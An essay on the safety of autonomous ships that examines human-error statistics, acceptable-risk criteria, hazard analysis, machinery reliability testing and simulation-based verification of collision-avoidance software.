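Advocates of autonomous ships often say that human error causes about 80 percent of accidents, so removing the crew should prevent most of them. *The Impact of Autonomous Ships on Safety at Sea* (de Vos, Hekkenberg and Valdez Banda, 2021) reports figures from about 60 to 90 percent in the literature, but few of the sources had done their own research. Two of the papers checked relied on a third, which relied on studies from the early 1990s. Some writers attribute the 80 percent figure to a British research board in 1976. Wróbel (2021) calls the figure a myth in the title of a later paper, *Searching for the origins of the myth*.

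EMSA's current figure, 78.8 percent, is the share of contributing factors that count as human, not the share of accidents. Investigators break an accident down into events, such as a wrong turn or a failed pump, and list the factors that contributed to each event. EMSA counts a factor as human if it falls in a category called "human behaviour" or if it contributed to a human action. The summary at the front of the overview, however, presents the figure as a share of investigated accidents. In the Greek press, Naftemporiki's *Λιγότερα ναυτικά ατυχήματα κατέγραψε η EMSA το 2024* went further and called human behaviour the main cause of 79 percent of incidents.

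The definition of "human behaviour" is also very broad, and includes maintenance, ship design and the purchase of equipment. By EMSA's percentages, about 12 of the 78.8 points come from human factors behind equipment failures, and about 17 more from environmental factors, such as weather or working conditions, that contributed to a human action. Poor design and bad weather can still contribute to accidents on a ship without a crew.

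Even when a crew member did make the fatal mistake, a ship without a crew might still have had the accident. De Vos and colleagues explain that crews often fix system failures without anyone reporting them. If the crew fails to fix one, the investigators may record a human error. The database therefore leaves out most of the failures that crews fix.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 dangerous faults a year and its crews correct 990 of them. The other ten cause accidents, and investigators attribute eight of these, or 80 percent, to human error in the crew's response. If software replaced the crews and corrected 980 of the same 1,000 faults, there would be no crew errors but 20 accidents, twice as many as before.

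People also check each other's work, and IMarEST's *Common misunderstandings about the human element* points out that removing a person removes part of that checking. Some human error also remains, because people still write the software and supervise it from shore. Autonomous ships will not necessarily be more dangerous, and software has the real advantage of not falling asleep on watch. But the 80 percent figure does not measure how many accidents software would prevent.

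### Reworking old accidents without a crew

A better method is to ask what would have happened in actual accidents with nobody aboard. Wróbel, Montewka and Kujala (2017), in *Towards the assessment of potential impact of unmanned vessels on maritime transportation*, did this with 100 investigation reports involving 119 vessels. They chose accidents from parts of the voyage likely to become unmanned, which left out most harbour navigation.

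For each accident, they asked whether it would have been more or less likely on an unmanned ship, and whether the consequences would have been better or worse. To assess likelihood, they sorted the causes into 21 categories and judged how removing the crew would affect each one. For example, they expected hardware faults to cause more accidents because nobody would be aboard to adjust or repair equipment. To assess consequences, they looked at what the crew did after the accident. If the crew had to enter an enclosed space, reconfigure equipment by hand or rescue people from another ship, they generally judged that the outcome would have been worse without a crew. They treated deaths or serious injuries on board as a reason to expect a better outcome on an unmanned ship.

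The last column of this table adds up the cases in which, from their descriptions, the outcome would have been worse.

| Type of accident | Cases | Less likely unmanned | More likely | No clear difference | Worse consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 33 | 24 | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| Fire or explosion | 24 | 6 | 7 | 11 | 16 |
| Collision | 19 | 16 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Flooding | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
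| Loss of stability, structural failure, cargo damage and others | 15 | 0 | 2 | 13 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 47 | 16 | 37 | 51 |

The safety advantage of autonomous vessels is almost entirely in navigation. Groundings and collisions made up 52 percent of the accidents that Wróbel and colleagues sampled, but 73 percent of accidents worldwide in the statistics they cite. Reweighting their results to match the worldwide figure raises the share of accidents that would be less likely with autonomous vessels from 47 to about 60 percent.

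Fire is the clearest example of the disadvantage. In 2010 a chemical exploded in a container aboard the *Charlotte Maersk*, and the crew and outside helpers needed about 24 hours to bring the fire under control. Firefighters later had to open containers to put out smaller fires inside. Wróbel and colleagues concluded that an unmanned ship would have been just as likely to catch fire, and that putting the fire out remotely would have been nearly impossible.

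The study's result for collisions depends heavily on the assumption that the control system could handle most normal conditions and detect unexpected situations in ample time. Many of the collisions happened because officers kept a poor lookout, so a system assumed to keep a good one would avoid them. The 16 collisions are therefore best read as an estimate of how many an adequate system could prevent, not as evidence that any real system is adequate. Wróbel and colleagues had no data on accidents that crews had prevented, and they rated only about 30 percent of their answers as having low uncertainty. Their method also cannot identify new accidents that software might cause.

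de Vos and colleagues avoided guessing how many accidents software would prevent. They took serious accidents from 2000 to 2018 from a commercial database covering the whole world, left out passenger ships and ships built before 1980, and counted the lives and ships lost by accident type, ship type and ship size. They then calculated the losses avoided in six scenarios, which ranged from automating only small cargo ships to automating nearly every type in the data. The share of navigation accidents prevented was a variable, and other accidents stayed at their existing level.

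They found that automating cargo ships shorter than 120 metres would bring the largest benefit, because those ships account for most recorded losses of both ships and lives. They also concluded that safety at sea would improve even if autonomous navigation prevented no accidents, because fewer people would be aboard. The data leave out deaths from workplace accidents such as falls, so the benefit to seafarers may be larger than calculated.

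This is a good argument for taking people off small cargo ships, but it is little help in determining how reliable the software has to be. De Vos and colleagues assumed that accidents would not increase, reasoning that nobody would accept autonomous ships otherwise. An administration deciding whether to accept an autonomous ship can't rely on that assumption.

### IMO's criteria for acceptable risk

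IMO has long had numerical criteria for acceptable risk, in its guidelines on formal safety assessment, the method it uses to weigh proposed rules. They set limits on a person's chance of dying in a year from accidents on ships:

| Person at risk | Intolerable above | Target for new ships | Negligible below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew member | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Passenger | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
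| Member of the public ashore | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |

Between the intolerable and negligible levels, the owner has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means adopting every safety measure whose cost is not out of proportion to its benefit. The guidelines suggest about $3 million per death averted as a benchmark.

These figures could help define intolerable risk, which the MASS Code defines circularly, but they fit a crewless ship badly. In the night crossing, the people at risk are the crew of the cargo vessel. They are seafarers, which suggests the 1 in 1,000 limit, but they did not choose to work on or near a crewless ship, which makes them more like the public ashore.

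The choice of row would hardly matter for a single ship, because each seafarer meets it so rarely. Suppose a crewless ship has one serious collision per 1,000 years, and one such collision in ten kills one person on the other vessel. That is one death per 10,000 ship-years. If this risk is spread over the 5,000 seafarers who pass the ship in a year, each faces a risk of 2 in 100 million, so far below "negligible" that a much worse ship would also pass. Limits on individual risk have to cover all the ships a person meets, so an administration would need a separate limit for each ship's total harm to others.

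The ALARP test can also be weak here. Suppose that giving the second radar its own power supply costs $200,000 and halves the risk of a fatal collision over a 25-year life. It would avert 0.00125 deaths, at $160 million each. If only lives counted, the owner could refuse to install it. The guidelines also let the analyst subtract economic benefits from the cost, and counting avoided damage to ships and cargo might change the result. An administration that wanted the separate supply anyway would do better to cite the Code's requirement for independent layers of protection.

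### Finding the hazards

Accident statistics contain few cases of software misjudging a crossing situation, because until recently software didn't make such judgments. Montewka, Wróbel and colleagues, in *Challenges, solution proposals and research directions in safety and risk assessment*, argue that the new hazards of autonomous ships need attention at the design stage. Two methods for this are EMSA's Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT), which DNV developed for the agency, and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which is based on Nancy Leveson's work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

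RBAT has five parts. Applied to the night crossing, they would go roughly like this:

1. The analysts describe how the ship uses automation. They divide the voyage into phases, functions and control actions, and note who or what performs and supervises each one. Here the phase is coastal passage, the function is collision avoidance and the action is the choice of a turn. The software performs it and the shore operator supervises.
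2. They consider how the action could go wrong and what the worst outcome would be. After the radar failure, the software might misjudge the other vessel's distance and turn too late. The worst outcome is a collision that kills people on the cargo vessel.
3. They look for safeguards that would still work. The operator's override looks like one, but with the link down it is worthless. A separate program that slows the ship if another vessel comes too close might count, provided it does not depend on the same faulty picture.
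4. They rate the risk by combining the severity of the outcome with the strength of the safeguards. The rating does not need a failure probability for the software, which nobody could estimate with much confidence.
5. If the risk is too high, they add protection and repeat the assessment. They might require the ship to slow down as soon as it loses a radar, while the operator can still help.

STPA looks at control instead of starting from component failures. Its first step is to name the losses to prevent, here deaths and the loss of a ship, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as coming too close to another vessel or to shallow water. The second is to draw the control structure, in which the operator directs the navigation software, the software commands the rudder and engine, and sensor readings flow back. The third is to ask how each command could be unsafe. For the command to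 turn to starboard, the analyst would consider four possibilities:

- The software never gives the command, because it is still waiting for the operator.
- It gives the command when the sandbank leaves no room to turn.
- It gives the command too late, after the cargo vessel has begun its own avoiding action.
- It ends the turn too soon and brings the ship back across the other vessel's path.

The fourth step is to work out how each of these could happen. For example, two programs can conflict. The collision-avoidance software plans a turn that depends on a speed of 12 knots, but a minute later the link fails and the fallback software cuts the engine. The ship then turns too slowly to clear the cargo vessel. Both programs did what their designers specified, so a search for broken parts would probably miss the problem.

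STPA is better for finding this kind of conflict, and RBAT is better for ranking hazards and deciding which need more protection. Both depend on the analysts thinking of the right scenarios. Neither produces a failure rate to compare with that of conventional ships, so a numerical target has to come from somewhere else.

### A target for each encounter

Suppose an administration allows an autonomous ship one serious collision per 1,000 ship-years. This rate lies between the estimates of 6.5 and 0.4 derived from EMSA's data, and IMO's formal safety assessment guidelines class it as "remote". If the ship has 5,000 encounters a year that need action, or about 14 a day, then 1,000 ship-years contain five million encounters. If nothing else prevents a collision when the ship fails, it may fail in only one of them, so the permitted chance of failure is 1 in 5 million per encounter.

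The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Permitted failures per encounter |
|---|---|
| None | 2 in 10 million |
| 500 encounters a year instead of 5,000 | 2 in a million |
| Only one failure in 100 ends in a serious collision | 2 in 100,000 |
| 6.5 serious collisions allowed per 1,000 ship-years | 1.3 in a million |
| 0.4 collisions allowed per 1,000 ship-years | 8 in 100 million |

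With all three lenient assumptions, the ship could fail about once in 770 encounters, while the strictest row allows one failure in 12.5 million. These limits differ by a factor of about 16,000, so the administration can learn very little from a per-encounter target unless the developer also states the assumptions behind it.

The third row is probably the most important. When one ship fails to give way, the ships may still miss each other by luck, or the other vessel may act in time, as the COLREGs allow and eventually require. The ratio of one collision per 100 failures is a guess, and it depends partly on the skill of officers on other ships. Designing an autonomous ship around this ratio would mean relying on those officers as a safety system. A larger share of failures could also end in collision as autonomous ships become common, particularly if both ships in an encounter run the same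 software and make the same mistake.

An average per encounter also treats all encounters alike. Most of the 5,000 might be simple crossings in open water, with perhaps ten a year as awkward as the night crossing. If nearly all the risk came from those ten, the ship could fail in 1 in 10,000 such encounters and still average one collision per 1,000 years. Testers would learn more from difficult cases than from another thousand easy ones, though demonstrating even a 1 in 10,000 failure rate would take a lot of testing.

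### Equal safety or a stricter standard

The main argument for equal safety is that a stricter standard can lead to more deaths. If an autonomous ship would harm other people no more often than the ship it replaces, and would also take a crew out of danger, refusing to approve it until it is ten times safer keeps that crew at sea for no benefit. This argument is strongest for small cargo ships, given what de Vos and colleagues found about them.

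There are several arguments for requiring autonomous ships to be safer than the average conventional ship. That average is a low standard because it includes badly run ships. de Vos and colleagues cite a more demanding criterion from earlier work, that autonomous ships should be at least as safe as the most advanced manned ones. IMO's own guidelines make the targets for new ships ten times stricter than the limits for existing ones, so a stricter standard for new technology would not be unusual. A fault in shared software can also affect a hundred ships on the same day, whereas a tired officer endangers only one. And people on other vessels bear some of the risk while the owner saves on crew wages.

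Equal safety seems the right standard for the harm a ship actually does, provided that the comparison is with a well-run modern ship on the same route and covers each group at risk separately. Fewer deaths among the crew should not offset more collisions with fishing boats, nor should fewer collisions offset a fire that burns until the ship drifts ashore. A stricter figure is justified at approval because the estimates are so uncertain. If an administration knows a ship's collision rate only to within a factor of ten, it should approve the ship only if the estimated rate is at most a tenth of the limit. It can reduce that margin as evidence from service narrows the uncertainty. The risk that a fault in shared software could affect many ships is a reason to release updates to a few ships at a time, which addresses that risk more directly than a lower target for each ship.

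## Reliability calculations and endurance tests

A ship can carry out a decision only if the necessary machinery works. In the night crossing, the container ship cannot turn behind the cargo vessel if its steering has failed. Engineers have decades of failure records for pumps, valves and engines, but nearly all come from equipment that people were on hand to repair, unlike the machinery on a crewless ship.

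### What engineers do at sea

When a pump leaks on a crewed ship, an engineer can switch to the spare and replace the seal, so the ship soon has two working pumps again. Without a crew, the leaking pump stays broken until the next port.

Engineers also find faults that no instrument has picked up. *Autonomous Ships from the Perspective of Operation and Maintenance* (Eriksen, 2021), a doctoral thesis by a former chief engineer, includes a study of near misses. From 7,205 reports, he selected the 481 that could have developed into a serious accident. People aboard had discovered 87 percent of these, and alarms or measuring instruments had detected the rest. People had discovered 94 percent of the near misses that could have led to a fire.

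These figures probably overstate how much a ship depends on its crew. Crews write the near-miss reports, and they may be more likely to report an oil leak they found by chance than an alarm that worked. Eriksen expects that existing sensors would have caught many of the faults eventually. But the delay matters, because a fire detector responds to smoke, flame or heat, and by then the ship is on fire or very close to it.

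By his assessment, a crewless ship could contain about half of the fire and flooding incidents but could not repair the fault. Containing a leak often means shutting down the leaking system, which leaves the ship with less reserve capacity for the rest of the voyage. The study has little bearing on collisions in open water, because 92 percent of the near misses involving contact with another ship or object happened during manoeuvring, at anchor or in port.

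### A cooling system with nobody to mend it

*An RCM approach for assessing reliability challenges and maintenance needs* (Eriksen, Utne and Lützen, 2021), reprinted in the thesis, examines one machinery system in detail. RCM, or reliability-centred maintenance, is a method from the aviation industry. Analysts list what each piece of equipment does, how it can fail and what would follow, then look for maintenance or design changes that would help.

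One group of researchers studied the freshwater cooling system of a cargo ship about 75 metres long with a single main engine. If the cooling stops, the engine soon shuts down, and the ship has no other means of propulsion. Because failure data for ships are scarce, the researchers took their figures from OREDA, a handbook of equipment failures in the oil and gas industry. They then rated the risk of each type of failure as low, medium or high.

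The clearest results concern the cooler that removes heat from the engine's lubricating oil, which can fail in ten ways:

| Situation | Failure types with high risk |
|---|---|
| Crew aboard | 0 of 10 |
| No crew, one-day voyage | 6 of 10 |
| No crew, 14-day voyage | 8 of 10 |
| No crew, after redesign | 0 of 10 |

The two extra failures on the longer voyage are slow leaks, which have little effect in a day but can drain the system in two weeks.

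The equipment broke down about as often with or without a crew, but the consequences differed. Routine maintenance was not an obstacle, since on four comparable ships this system needed only about 2.5 hours of planned work a month, which engineers could do in port. However, this system accounts for only a small part of the maintenance a whole ship needs.

In their redesign, Eriksen, Utne and Lützen added a second cooler and gave both coolers double walls, so that a leak would run into the gap between the walls instead of putting water in the engine's oil. The pumps and the temperature control valve also needed extra units. These changes reduced every risk to an acceptable level. But a crewed ship with the same improvements would be at least as safe, so the calculation does not support the idea that removing engineers makes machinery more reliable.

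The analysis assumes open sea, fair weather and no immediate danger of collision or grounding, so a stopped engine means lost time and money for the owner. If the engine stopped near the sandbank in the night crossing, the ship could be lost. The analysis also leaves out possible failures of the sensors and remotely operated valves that a crewless ship would need.

Better monitoring is the usual way to compensate for the lack of a maintenance crew. Russell and Niculita, in *A PHM implementation framework for MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships)*, conclude that removing the crew calls for more monitoring and analysis. Monitoring lets owners replace worn parts before a voyage, but it helps little when a seal breaks in mid-ocean.

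### Failure rates and spare pumps

A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of running time. If a pump fails on average once in 24,000 hours, its failure rate is 1/24,000 per hour. Its mean time between failures (MTBF) is the inverse, 24,000 hours, or 1,000 days.

Most calculations in this field assume a constant failure rate, so a two-year-old pump is as likely to fail tomorrow as a new one. Under this assumption, the chance that a unit with failure rate λ runs for a time t without failing is e^(−λt). A pump with a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 1,000 days therefore has a chance of e^(−1), or only 37 percent, of running that long without failing.

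Equipment tends to fail more often when it is new, because of faults in manufacture or assembly, and again when it wears out. OREDA's data mostly leave out both periods. Eriksen, Utne and Lützen therefore treat its failure rates as minimum estimates, so their results are probably too favourable.

A spare unit helps a great deal, but less on a long voyage. If the spare cannot fail while idle and always starts when needed, the chance that both pumps fail during a voyage of length t is:

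1 − e^(−λt) × (1 + λt)

When λt is small, this is close to (λt)²/2, so doubling the length of the voyage makes a double failure about four times as likely. With the 1,000-day pump, the chance of a double failure is 97 in a million on one 14-day voyage, but only 7 in a million in total over fourteen one-day voyages with repairs in port after each. Eriksen and Lützen found the same ratio of almost fourteen in another of the thesis's papers. On a crewed ship, voyage length hardly matters, because engineers can usually repair the first pump before the second fails.

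### When the spare fails too

The formula for two pumps also assumes that they fail independently. But a flooded compartment or a loss of power can stop both at once, and a technician who fits a seal wrongly in one pump may do the same in the other. Engineers call these common-cause failures.

If two units each fail on 1 percent of voyages and their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01 percent of voyages (1 percent of 1 percent). If a tenth of each unit's failures instead come from causes that disable both, these shared causes stop the pair on 0.1 percent of voyages. Each unit still fails from separate causes on 0.9 percent, and two such failures coincide on about 0.008 percent. Both units therefore fail on about 0.11 percent of voyages, about eleven times the figure for independent failures.

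Adding a third unit makes surprisingly little difference:

| Share of failures that disable every unit | Two units: all fail | Three units: all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% of voyages | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.108% | 0.100% |

Shared causes produce most double failures whenever the shared fraction of failures is larger than each unit's chance of failing on the voyage. They therefore matter more as the individual pumps become more reliable. Eriksen and Lützen reached this conclusion for pumps by assuming 1 percent of failures were shared. For the 1,000-day pump, that assumption adds 140 double failures per million 14-day voyages, more than the 97 that arise by coincidence.

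The remedy is to make the units different and keep them apart, for example by putting the pumps in separate compartments with separate power supplies. The MASS Code's preference for independent layers of protection is therefore sensible, but that independence is hard to quantify. Double failures are rare, so the shared fraction is much harder to measure than the failure rate of one pump. Designers can also buy better components instead of more of them, but *Statistical reliability analysis of marine systems with varied levels of redundancy* (2024) points out that they have little guidance on which option is better.

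Duplication is least useful against software errors. Two computers running the same collision-avoidance program protect the ship if one loses power, but if the program misreads a crossing situation, both will command the same wrong turn. The fraction of such failures shared by both computers is therefore practically 100 percent.

### How long could an engine be left alone?

In *A multinomial process tree for reliability assessment of machinery in autonomous ships*, Abaei, Hekkenberg and BahooToroody (2021) tried to estimate how long a main engine could run unattended. Their benchmark was the target set by MUNIN, a European research project on crewless merchant ships, of at least 500 hours (about 21 days) without human intervention.

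They had no records of engines left to run until they failed, so they used engineers' estimates of how often crews maintained and repaired nine parts of the engine and its drive, such as the clutch and the propeller shaft seal. They counted planned maintenance as a sign of a minor failure that the crew had just prevented, and an unplanned repair as a critical failure that would stop the ship.

The process tree in the title is a branching diagram in which the engine either stays in normal condition or leaves it and needs maintenance or repair. Abaei and colleagues first treated all values of each branch's probability as equally plausible, then used Bayesian statistics to adjust the probabilities to the engineers' estimates. They used the results to simulate 1,000 days of operation. With a limit of two critical failures per 1,000 days, the engine ran for 912 hours (38 days) before it exceeded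 the limit, nearly twice the MUNIN target.

The result of 912 hours (38 days) deserves little weight. The engineers estimated frequencies on a five-point scale, with each step roughly a tenfold change. The result is also very sensitive to the chosen limit, since allowing three critical failures per 1,000 days instead of two raises it to 84 days. About 21 percent of the simulated outcomes were critical failures, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's estimate that the engine needs a critical repair about once in a ship's lifetime.

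The estimates also describe engines that people were looking after. According to the model, this engine most probably needs planned maintenance at least ten times a year, or about every five weeks. An unattended run of 38 days would be slightly longer than that interval.

Abaei and colleagues acknowledge that they left out auxiliary systems and that their result does not guarantee a reliable engine room. Their result is therefore compatible with the high risks that Eriksen, Utne and Lützen found in the cooling system, since an engine may well be reliable for five weeks even if its cooling equipment is not. The thesis *Power and Propulsion Systems on Board Unmanned Naval Vessels* looked at the whole power and propulsion system and starts from the position that such systems are not yet reliable enough for large uncrewed vessels.

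Two follow-up papers from 2022, *A probabilistic Model to Evaluate the Resilience of Unattended Machinery Plants* (Abaei, Hekkenberg and colleagues) and *On reliability assessment of ship machinery system* (BahooToroody, Abaei and colleagues), apply related models to short-sea merchant ships. More elaborate statistics can describe the uncertainty better, but removing much of it requires data from machinery that has run unattended.

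### What a test without failures proves

The direct approach is to run the machinery for a time T and see whether it fails. To work out how long the test should be, start with machinery that is only just bad enough to reject, with a constant failure rate λ. Its chance of getting through the test is e^(−λT). The buyer wants this chance to be small, because otherwise bad machinery would often pass. If C is the confidence the buyer wants, the chance of a pass should be 1 − C:

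e^(−λT) = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives the length of the test:

T = −ln(1 − C) / λ

If the buyer wants to establish an MTBF with 95 percent confidence, the machinery has to run without a failure for three times that MTBF, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. A single failure lengthens the test to about 4.7 times the MTBF.

If a test has 95 percent confidence, machinery with an unacceptable failure rate would pass it at most one time in 20. The chance that machinery which has passed is good may not be 95 percent, because it also depends on how good such machinery usually is.

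### The 720-hour rule

The US Congress required such a test in section 122 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2021. Machinery intended for certain uncrewed naval vessels must run for 720 continuous hours, or 30 days, without maintenance or repair. Section 122 of the Senate's bill, reproduced on the website Bill Sponsor, is headed "Limitation on Navy medium and large unmanned surface vessels". Congress also provided only $238.9 million of the $579.9 million the Navy had requested that year to develop large uncrewed surface and undersea vehicles, according to O'Rourke (2021), in *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles*.

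Thirty days without anyone touching the machinery sounds demanding, and for an engine room it is. As statistical evidence, however, one successful run is weak:

| Confidence | MTBF that one 720-hour run supports | Chance of completing a 30-day voyage with that MTBF |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,039 hours | 50% |
| 80% | 447 hours | 20% |
| 95% | 240 hours | 5% |

At 95 percent confidence, the run rules out only machinery that breaks down more often than once every ten days on average. A ship whose machinery just met this standard would complete one 30-day voyage in 20. The last column follows from the first because the voyage is as long as the test.

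A navy would presumably want more like a 90 percent chance of completing the voyage. If the true chance were only 90 percent, the probability of n successes in a row would be 0.9^n, which first falls below 5 percent at n = 29. So the navy needs 29 runs without a failure to demonstrate that chance with 95 percent confidence, or 46 runs if one fails. To demonstrate a 99 percent chance, it needs 299 failure-free runs.

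Twenty-nine 30-day runs would take one set of machinery 870 days, not counting servicing between runs, while 29 sets running at the same time could finish in a month. The two programmes provide the same evidence only if the failure rate is constant, which is not the case for real machinery. Testing 29 new engines for a month would not show how they wear in their second year, and testing a single engine repeatedly would not show how much engines differ from one another.

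The 720-hour rule is still useful because some failures are not random. If a filter clogs after two weeks, or an engine burns more lubricating oil in a month than its tank can hold, nearly every copy will have the same problem and one run will reveal it. Such faults are likely in machinery designed on the assumption that an engineer would check it every few hours. A test on land, though, would leave out the ship's motion and much of the salt and damp.

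Buyers can also use service records. An engine type with hundreds of units at sea has accumulated far more running hours than any test programme could. But crews maintained those engines, so an analyst would have to go through the logs and count every time an engineer prevented a stoppage.

### A ship without room for a crew

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, ran the No Manning Required Ship (NOMARS) programme, whose designers did not have to allow for people aboard at any point in the voyage. The resulting vessel, *Defiant*, is about 55 metres long, weighs about 240 tonnes without fuel or cargo, and has no living quarters. Its builders finished construction in early 2025 and began testing it in the water. When DARPA christened the ship that August, it was planning a long demonstration at sea to test reliability and endurance.

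Designing a ship to run without a crew aboard frees the space and weight that cabins, passageways and drinking water would take up. Designers can use both for spare machinery, and can put units where an engineer could not reach them. But they cannot assume that somebody will tighten a loose fitting. The design of the cooling system that Eriksen, Utne and Lützen studied relies on that assumption.

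The formula applies to *Defiant* as well. A 90-day voyage without losing propulsion would support an MTBF of 30 days at 95 percent confidence, though the ship is meant to stay out for months. A log of every component that failed would be more useful evidence. If the ship finished the voyage with only one of its several generators working, the log would show how close it came to stopping. A long voyage with nobody aboard would also produce data on how equipment fails without engineers' help, which handbooks like OREDA can't provide.

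### Why collisions are harder to test for

The same formula works for collisions, with ship-years in place of running hours. To show with 95 percent confidence that a type of ship has fewer than 0.01 collisions per ship-year, its owners need about 300 ship-years without a collision. A fleet of 20 ships would take 15 years to accumulate that many. For the stricter example target of one serious collision per 1,000 ship-years, the same fleet would need 150 years.

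A ship whose true collision rate is exactly at the limit of 0.01 per ship-year has only a 5 percent chance of completing 300 ship-years without a collision. To have a 90 percent chance, its rate must be about 28 times lower, or one collision in roughly 2,850 ship-years. An administration that required this test would therefore reject many ships that were safe enough.

The constant-rate assumption is also weaker for decisions than for pumps. A ship's collision rate changes with its route, the season and the traffic, and it may change with each software update. If the developer of the 20-ship fleet releases a new version every three months, each version accumulates only five ship-years. Five ship-years without a collision are enough to show a rate below 0.6 per ship-year, or one collision per ship every 20 months. Evidence from earlier versions counts only if the developer can show that the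 update left the relevant behaviour unchanged.

Measuring failures per difficult encounter instead of per year does not reduce the testing required. Demonstrating a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 encounters takes about 30,000 encounters without a failure. If each ship has ten such encounters a year, this again comes to 3,000 ship-years.

Owners could show sooner that a ship meets its collision limit by counting failures to give way properly, whether or not a collision follows. If one such failure in 100 ends in a collision, a limit of 0.01 collisions per ship-year corresponds to one failure per ship-year, and three ship-years without a failure would be enough to support it. But if the true figure is one in 10, the same three ship-years support a limit of 0.1 collisions per ship-year, ten times the intended limit.

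## Simulation tests of collision avoidance

It would take 3,000 ship-years at sea to meet 30,000 difficult encounters. If each encounter lasts 20 minutes and the simulator runs ten times faster than real time, one computer can simulate them all in about six weeks, and 100 computers can do it in ten hours. Nobody gets hurt when the software fails in a simulation, and the developer can fix the fault and rerun exactly the same encounter.

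Simulation therefore has to supply most of the evidence on collision avoidance. In *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems*, Pedersen and colleagues (2020) argue that sea trials are not enough to make autonomous navigation safe to deploy. DNV's *Proving the case for simulation-based testing* makes a similar argument about highly automated ships in general. DNV has an interest in this conclusion because it develops tools for such testing, but the arithmetic supports the conclusion.

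### What a simulated encounter needs

Pedersen and colleagues describe a test system that includes a "digital twin", a set of mathematical models of the ship and its equipment. The system also has a virtual world with weather, a chart and other traffic, and a program that creates scenarios, runs them and evaluates the results.

The model of the ship determines how quickly it can carry out a command. Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation*, use a simple one. A ship has a position (x, y), a heading φ and a speed v, which change at these rates:

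x′ = v cos φ, y′ = v sin φ, φ′ = ω, v′ = a

The controller chooses the turning rate ω and the acceleration a, within limits. The simulated container ship can turn at up to 0.03 radians per second, so a 90-degree turn takes at least 52 seconds. The tanker needs about 200 seconds for the same turn. In this model a ship reaches its full turning rate at once, but a real ship takes time to start turning and slides sideways as it turns. The model therefore probably makes late turns look safer than they are.

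Sensor errors also matter because the software works out another vessel's course from a series of measured positions. A one-degree bearing error misplaces a vessel three nautical miles away by about 97 metres sideways, and random errors like this can make a steady course look like a turn. Heavy rain may also hide several small boats from the radar at once, which a simulator that adds separate random errors to each boat's position would almost never reproduce.

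The other ships in a simulation have to behave plausibly, because most encounters at sea end safely through the actions of both crews. The tester also needs a pass criterion, ideally one that a computer can apply automatically to thousands of runs.

### A handful of scenarios

*On the Verification and Validation of AI Navigation Algorithms* (Porres, Azimi and colleagues, 2021) examined 132 papers from 2010 to 2020 on navigation and collision avoidance for surface vessels. In 86 of them, the researchers simulated between 1 and 12 scenarios, often designed by hand. Three papers used a real or model boat, and the other 43 reported no verification or validation. About 82 percent of the papers involved only one other ship, and only 48 percent followed the COLREGs.

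A few standard encounters are enough to show that a new idea works, which may be the only purpose of a research paper, but they are very weak evidence of safety. Even if the software passed 12 randomly drawn encounters, that result would rule out only failure rates above about 22 percent, by the reasoning behind the zero-failure formula. Encounters that the developer designs are worse evidence than random ones, because the developer probably thought of the same situations when writing the software.

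As an alternative, Porres and colleagues propose training a neural network to select scenarios that are likely to be difficult. A simulator runs the scenarios the network selects, and the results train the network further. They used this method to create 6,000 scenarios for a learned controller and report that it produced test sets of mostly challenging scenarios.

Practice has improved in places; Krasowski and colleagues, for example, ran 4,049 scenarios. But *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes staff of the classification society ABS, still presents only two: a head-on meeting, and a head-on meeting combined with a crossing, both near shallow water. The software kept at least 552 metres from other vessels in the first scenario and at least 597 metres in the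 second.

If the software finds no acceptable course and speed, it stops the vessel, which is not always safe at sea. In the head-on scenario the vessel kept its cruising speed throughout, so the test did not show what happens when it stops. Patil and colleagues plan a broader evaluation in a simulator that Texas A&M University and ABS are developing. Methods for large-scale testing now exist, but finding out how many developers use them would require repeating the 2021 survey.

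### Turning a rule into a score

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating requirements on quantities that change over time, such as the distance between two ships. A computer can check a simulated voyage against an STL requirement and calculate by how much the ship met or missed it.

Take the rule "stay at least 200 metres away". If d(t) is the distance to the other ship at time t, the rule requires d(t) ≥ 200 at every moment of the encounter. The score, which specialists call robustness, is the smallest value of d(t) − 200, or simply the smallest distance minus 200 metres:

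| Smallest distance in the run | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 350 m | +150 | Pass |
| 210 m | +10 | Pass |
| 120 m | −80 | Fail |

The score contains more information than the pass-or-fail result. The second run passed, but a slightly faster vessel on the same course might well have caused a failure, so a tester should simulate that case next.

If a rule requires the ship to turn by at least 30 degrees within a minute of detecting a crossing vessel, the score is the largest turn it made in that minute minus 30, so a turn of 24 degrees scores −6. When a ship has to meet two requirements together, the lower score counts, but a score in metres can't sensibly be compared with one in degrees. One remedy is to divide each score by its own limit. A score of +10 metres against a 200-metre limit becomes +0.05, and −6 degrees against the 30-degree limit becomes −0.2, so the run fails with −0.2.

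Distance alone is a poor criterion. In the night crossing, the container ship could speed up and pass 600 metres ahead of the cargo vessel. This would score +400 for distance but go against the rule that a give-way vessel should avoid crossing ahead. Torben and colleagues therefore wrote separate requirements for keeping a safe distance, completing the mission and following the COLREGs in *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (2022).

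The COLREGs rarely give numbers, so anyone who turns a rule into a formula has to choose them, and the choice can affect the score as much as the ship's behaviour does. Krasowski and colleagues scored a simulated tanker with a version of the crossing rule that gave it 90 seconds to complete its avoiding manoeuvre. The tanker followed the rule in 89.1 percent of 2,000 encounters. When they allowed 15 more seconds, the figure rose to 98 percent. An administration that uses such scores should therefore agree the limits before it sees the results.

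### Letting the scores choose the next test

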